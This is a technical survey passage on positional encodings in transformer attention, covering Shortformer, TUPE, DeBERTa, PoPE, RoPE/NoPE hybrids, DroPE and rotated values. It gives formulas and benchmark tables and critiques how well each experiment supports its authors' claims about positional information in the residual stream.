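Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, add sinusoidal vectors to the input of the query and key matrices in every layer, and leave the value matrix alone:

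$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The score has the same four terms as in the original Transformer's first layer, with $x$ in place of $e$. The head's output, $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, contains no position vector.

This choice had a practical reason. The model reads a long text in segments, reuses the vectors it computed for the previous segment, and renumbers the positions each time. With segments of 512 tokens, a token that the model first processes at position 700 becomes a cached token at position 188 in the next step. If its vector contained $p_{700}$, the cached copy would carry the wrong position. Instead, the model adds $p_{188}$ when it computes the new key.

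The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Position vectors added at the input, no cache | 18.65 |
| Position in queries and keys only, no cache | 19.35 |
| Position vectors added at the input, with cache | 41.59 |
| Position in queries and keys only, with cache | 17.85 |

The jump to 41.59 is indirect evidence about the features, because it shows how badly stored vectors work when they contain outdated positions. The 17.85 shows that Shortformer's vectors remain usable 512 positions away, but not that they are free of position. Training always moves cached tokens by the same distance, so the model could have adapted to whatever position information they contain. Press and colleagues claim only that the outputs contain no explicit position, and did not compare the vectors at different positions.

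Without the cache, keeping position out of the values raised perplexity by 0.7, about three times the baseline's standard deviation. This result goes against Tsai and colleagues' finding that models do better with position-free values, but it comes from a single comparison.

Shortformer's heads also have an easy way to write position into the stream. The score for the first token contains the term $p_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_0$, which varies with the query's position. A head can use this term to give the first token's value a large weight at some positions and a small weight at others, and later layers can read the result. With the causal mask alone, a head has much less control over how this weight changes with position.

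Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in their small models to keep position vectors out of the residual stream. This rules out one way of continuing a repeated sequence. In GPT-2, a head can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy its position vector, which a later head can use to attend to the position after it. If the values contain no position vectors, the first head has none to copy. The model can still solve the task by having an early head copy each token's identity to the next position. A later head then searches for the position that received a copy of the current token's identity.

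### Separate matrices for position and content

Ke and colleagues acted on their objections to the mixed terms in a version of BERT called TUPE. It adds nothing to the token embeddings. Every layer instead uses the score

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j + p_i^\top U_Q^\top U_K\, p_j}{\sqrt{2d_h}}$$

where $U_Q$ and $U_K$ are matrices for position alone. All layers share them, so the model computes the second term once per head and reuses it. The extra matrices add about 1% to BERT's parameters.

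The second term is the same for every text, so each head has a fixed positional kernel, as in ALiBi. The kernel's shape is much less constrained than ALiBi's. Some of the trained heads attend more to nearby positions, others attend more to earlier or later ones, and others spread their attention widely.

TUPE also treats the classification token differently from other tokens. BERT puts this token in front of each input and uses its final vector to represent the whole text. Position scores that favour nearby tokens would bias that vector towards the first few words. TUPE therefore replaces all position scores from this token with one learned number, and all position scores to it with another.

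The results are averages over GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Version of BERT | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| Position vectors added at the input | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices, all four terms | 83.64 |
| Separate matrices, mixed terms dropped | 83.81 |
| Mixed terms dropped, classification token treated separately (TUPE) | 84.47 |

Dropping the mixed terms evidently does no harm, but it accounts for only 0.17 of the 1.51-point improvement, which is weak evidence that it helps. The first step accounts for 0.68 points, but it also gives every layer direct access to the position vectors, so the gain may not come entirely from using separate matrices.

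As with ALiBi's kernel, the separation is exact only in the first layer. From the second layer on, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$ can include the same mixed terms that TUPE removed. Ke and colleagues did not measure how much positional information $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain.

DeBERTa, a Microsoft model from the same year, made nearly the opposite choice. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, kept both mixed terms and dropped the position-position term:

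$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j + q_i^\top k^R_{i-j} + k_j^\top q^R_{j-i}$$

Here $k^R$ and $q^R$ come from learned vectors for each offset, up to 512 tokens in either direction. The second term, like Shaw et al.'s key vectors, lets the query token give more weight to certain distances. The third lets the key token affect the distances from which it receives attention. He et al. give the example of *deep* and *learning*, which are much more closely connected when they are adjacent.

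Ke and colleagues point out that the two designs don't contradict each other, because TUPE drops terms that pair a word with an absolute position, while DeBERTa keeps terms that pair a word with a relative one. Removing either of these terms from DeBERTa lowered its accuracy on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, from 71.7% to 69.3% in one case and 69.6% in the other.

DeBERTa omits the position-position term on the grounds that it would add little information. But that term would be a bias for each offset, like T5's, and such biases work well on their own. DeBERTa can reproduce such a bias only if its queries or keys have a part that is the same for all tokens.

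DeBERTa adds absolute position vectors after its last layer, just before it predicts the missing words. The DeBERTa paper justifies this with the sentence *a new store opened beside the new mall*. If *store* and *mall* are both missing, each gap follows the word *new*, so the local context doesn't distinguish them. Relative positions do distinguish them, however, because *opened* follows the first gap and nothing follows the second, which weakens the example. Still, removing this step lowered RACE accuracy by 1.4 points. This suggests that the residual stream didn't already hold absolute position in a form the model could fully use, but it doesn't show what a probe of the stream would find. The earlier layers don't need to carry absolute position to the output, but the design doesn't prevent them from computing it from the two ends of the text.

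### Taking the phase away from the tokens

In a RoPE score, the phase of each rotation plane depends on the two tokens, so a token can change the distance at which it matches best. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this dependence. Their scheme, PoPE, uses the score

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{d_h} \sigma(q_{ic})\,\sigma(k_{jc})\,\cos\big((j-i)\,\omega_c + \delta_c\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$$

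The softplus function $\sigma$ makes every amplitude positive. The phase $\delta_c$ is a learned constant that doesn't depend on the tokens. Each coordinate has its own frequency, so a head has twice as many frequencies as with RoPE.

This separates content from position within each coordinate, but not completely within a head. Suppose all $\delta_c$ are zero, one key has a large amplitude only at frequency 1, and another has a large amplitude only at frequency 0.01. At offset 0 both cosines are 1, but at offset 3 they are −0.99 and 1.00. The tokens still affect how the score changes with distance, because they determine which frequencies have large amplitudes. With zero phases, though, every pair of tokens scores highest at offset 0.

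Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested the scheme on a task that combines content and position. The input is a string of 20 to 40 different letters, one letter from that string, and a shift of up to 15 places. The correct output is the letter at that shift from the given letter. In *gkTbMw*, for example, the letter three places to the left of *w* is *T*. The table gives accuracy over three runs.

| Scheme | Accuracy |
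|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 28.5% |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4% |
| RoPE | 11.2% |
| Learned absolute embeddings | 10.1% |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 1.9% |

This very large gap reflects how easily models learn the task from a million examples, not what each scheme can represent. The advantage was small on ordinary web text, where perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million.

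An ablation shows that fixing the phase can't be the whole reason for the improvement. Without softplus, the small model's perplexity was 21.57, no better than RoPE's. This fits the explanation, since a negative product of a query and a key coordinate has the same effect as shifting the phase by half a turn, which lets the tokens influence the phase again. But ReLU also prevents negative amplitudes, and with ReLU in place of softplus the perplexity was 21.55. ReLU sets many amplitudes to exactly zero, which may make training harder.

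PoPE changes only the attention scores, and the letter task shows why that can't keep all positional information out of the residual stream. At the last token, the model has to locate the named letter, whose position varies, before it can attend to one side of it. An earlier layer must therefore add useful information to the stream, which could be the distance to the named letter or the identities of each letter's neighbours. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues measured which frequencies the queries and keys use, but not what the stream contains.

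### Layers without rotation between rotary layers

Some models use RoPE in most layers and no positional encoding (NoPE) in the rest. In a NoPE layer, a head uses the same query-key matrix at every distance, so any information about order has to come from the residual stream vectors it reads. This design injects position in fewer layers, but it creates training pressure for the other layers to write position into the features.

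A 2025 paper, *RoPE to NoPE and Back Again*, proposed such a scheme, called RNoPE. Meta's Llama 4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, both from 2025, leave out the rotation in every fourth layer. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, describe how this helps with long texts. The rotary layers attend only to a nearby window, where all the rotation angles occurred in training, while the NoPE layers attend to the whole text.

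Other recent models replace the rotary layers with a different kind of attention. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.5 and OLMo Hybrid mix full attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Gemma 4 and MiMo-V2 mix full attention with sliding windows. A model can mix attention types and still use RoPE. Of these 2026 models, Liu and colleagues name only Kimi K3 as an example of full attention without explicit positional encoding.

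Liu and colleagues trained models with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens. Models that combined RoPE and NoPE had lower training loss and perplexity than models with RoPE alone, even at the training length. They also did better on longer texts, for which the NoPE scores are multiplied by the base-4,096 logarithm of the text length. This factor is 4/3 at 65,536 tokens, and it keeps attention from spreading too thinly over the extra tokens.

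When Liu and colleagues mixed both kinds of head within each layer, three rotary heads for every NoPE head worked best in most cases, so more NoPE is not always better. The NoPE heads directed attention well to the relevant part of a long text but spread it broadly. The rotary heads concentrated attention more, which the researchers interpret as reducing noise.

These experiments measure attention and accuracy, so they don't show whether the rotary layers of a mixed model write more positional information into the residual stream than those of an ordinary RoPE model. One would expect them to if the NoPE layers depend on that information.

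### Removing the rotation after training

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DroPE, a method that removes the rotations from every layer of a model trained with RoPE. This changes the score from $q_i^\top R(j-i)\,k_j$ to $q_i^\top k_j$. A short period of further training at the original text length then lets the model adapt.

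The idea is that rotations help a model learn but later prevent it from working on texts longer than those it was trained on. On a long text, the planes that rotate slowly reach angles that never occurred in training. The usual remedy is to slow these planes further, but attention heads use them to match content, so slowing them disturbs attention to distant tokens.

Gelberg and colleagues explain why rotations help early on by starting with a text of one repeated token. Without positional encoding, attention is uniform and the query and key matrices receive no gradient. With RoPE, the attention weights can favour some positions. But the weights don't affect the output for such a text, so the query and key matrices receive no gradient from the loss with RoPE either, which limits what the example shows.

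In their main theorem, they prove that at the start of training, when the token embeddings are all small and therefore close together, a NoPE model's attention has only a small preference for particular positions in every layer, and the gradient of that preference is small too. They also measured this gradient in untrained models and found that it was consistently larger with RoPE for heads that attend to the current or the previous token.

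The main experiment used models with half a billion parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens. The DroPE model had rotations for the first 14 billion tokens and none after that. It ended with the same perplexity as the RoPE model at the training length, and did better than a model that never had rotations. The next table gives success rates for finding hidden items in texts twice as long as those in training. NTK scaling and YaRN are two ways of slowing the planes' rotation.

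| Model | Items for several keys | Item for one of many keys | All items for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| NoPE | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| RNoPE with sliding windows | 5.2% | 25.6% | 20.6% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

DroPE has the best result in each column, though none of the models is reliable at this size. The mixed RNoPE model does worse than plain NoPE here, which fits poorly with the good results of Liu and colleagues. They trained on about three times as many tokens and increased the NoPE scores on long texts.

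DroPE also works on models that others have trained. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters, recovered over 95% of its performance after further training on less than 5 billion tokens, equal to under 1% of its original training data. After this training, its accuracy on a long-text retrieval test was 74.9%, compared with 48.3% for the original model with YaRN. For Llama 2 7B, the average score on three long-text tasks was 26.1 with DroPE and 21.9 with the best scaling method.

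Without the rotations, the model has to represent order in the residual stream. Heads that attend to the previous token then have to rely on information that earlier layers derived from the causal mask. The matching perplexity suggests that the model learns to do this quickly. A DroPE model should therefore have a larger positional component in its stream than the RoPE model it came from. Comparing the two would be an unusually clean test of this, because they have the same size, architecture and early training. Gelberg and colleagues compare perplexity, attention and task results, but not the stream vectors.

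### Rotating the values as well

The opposite choice is to put position into the values. Li says most models don't rotate the values because position should mainly influence where a head attends, while what the head copies should remain content. This is a reasonable design principle, but Li cites no experiment to support it.

Rotated values would carry absolute positions into the stream, but one can make the head's formula depend only on offsets by turning its average back by the query's position:

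$$W_O R(-i) \sum_j a_{ij}\, R(j)\, v_j = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, R(j-i)\, v_j$$

Each copied value now arrives rotated by an angle that depends on its distance from the query. This resembles Shaw and colleagues' distance vectors for values, except that the value is multiplied by a rotation instead of having a vector added to it. Later layers can read the distance more easily from an added vector, because its direction is the same whatever token the head copies. To read the distance from a rotation, a later layer needs some information about the unrotated value.

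This still lets absolute position into the stream, even in a text of one repeated token. Suppose a head with a causal mask attends evenly to everything it can see, and all values equal $v$. In a plane with frequency $\omega$, the average of the rotated copies is $v$ turned by $i\omega/2$ radians, in the direction opposite to RoPE's, and multiplied by

$$\frac{\sin\big((i+1)\,\omega/2\big)}{(i+1)\,\sin(\omega/2)}$$

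With $\omega = 0.01$, the angle is 0.05 radians at position 9, 0.50 at position 99 and 1.00 at position 199. The average keeps 100%, 96% and 84% of the original length at those positions. The angle grows by the same amount with every token, whereas the signal that a uniform head gets from a BOS token shrinks as $1/(i+1)$. A model with rotated values could therefore distinguish neighbouring positions far from the start more easily than an ordinary RoPE model.
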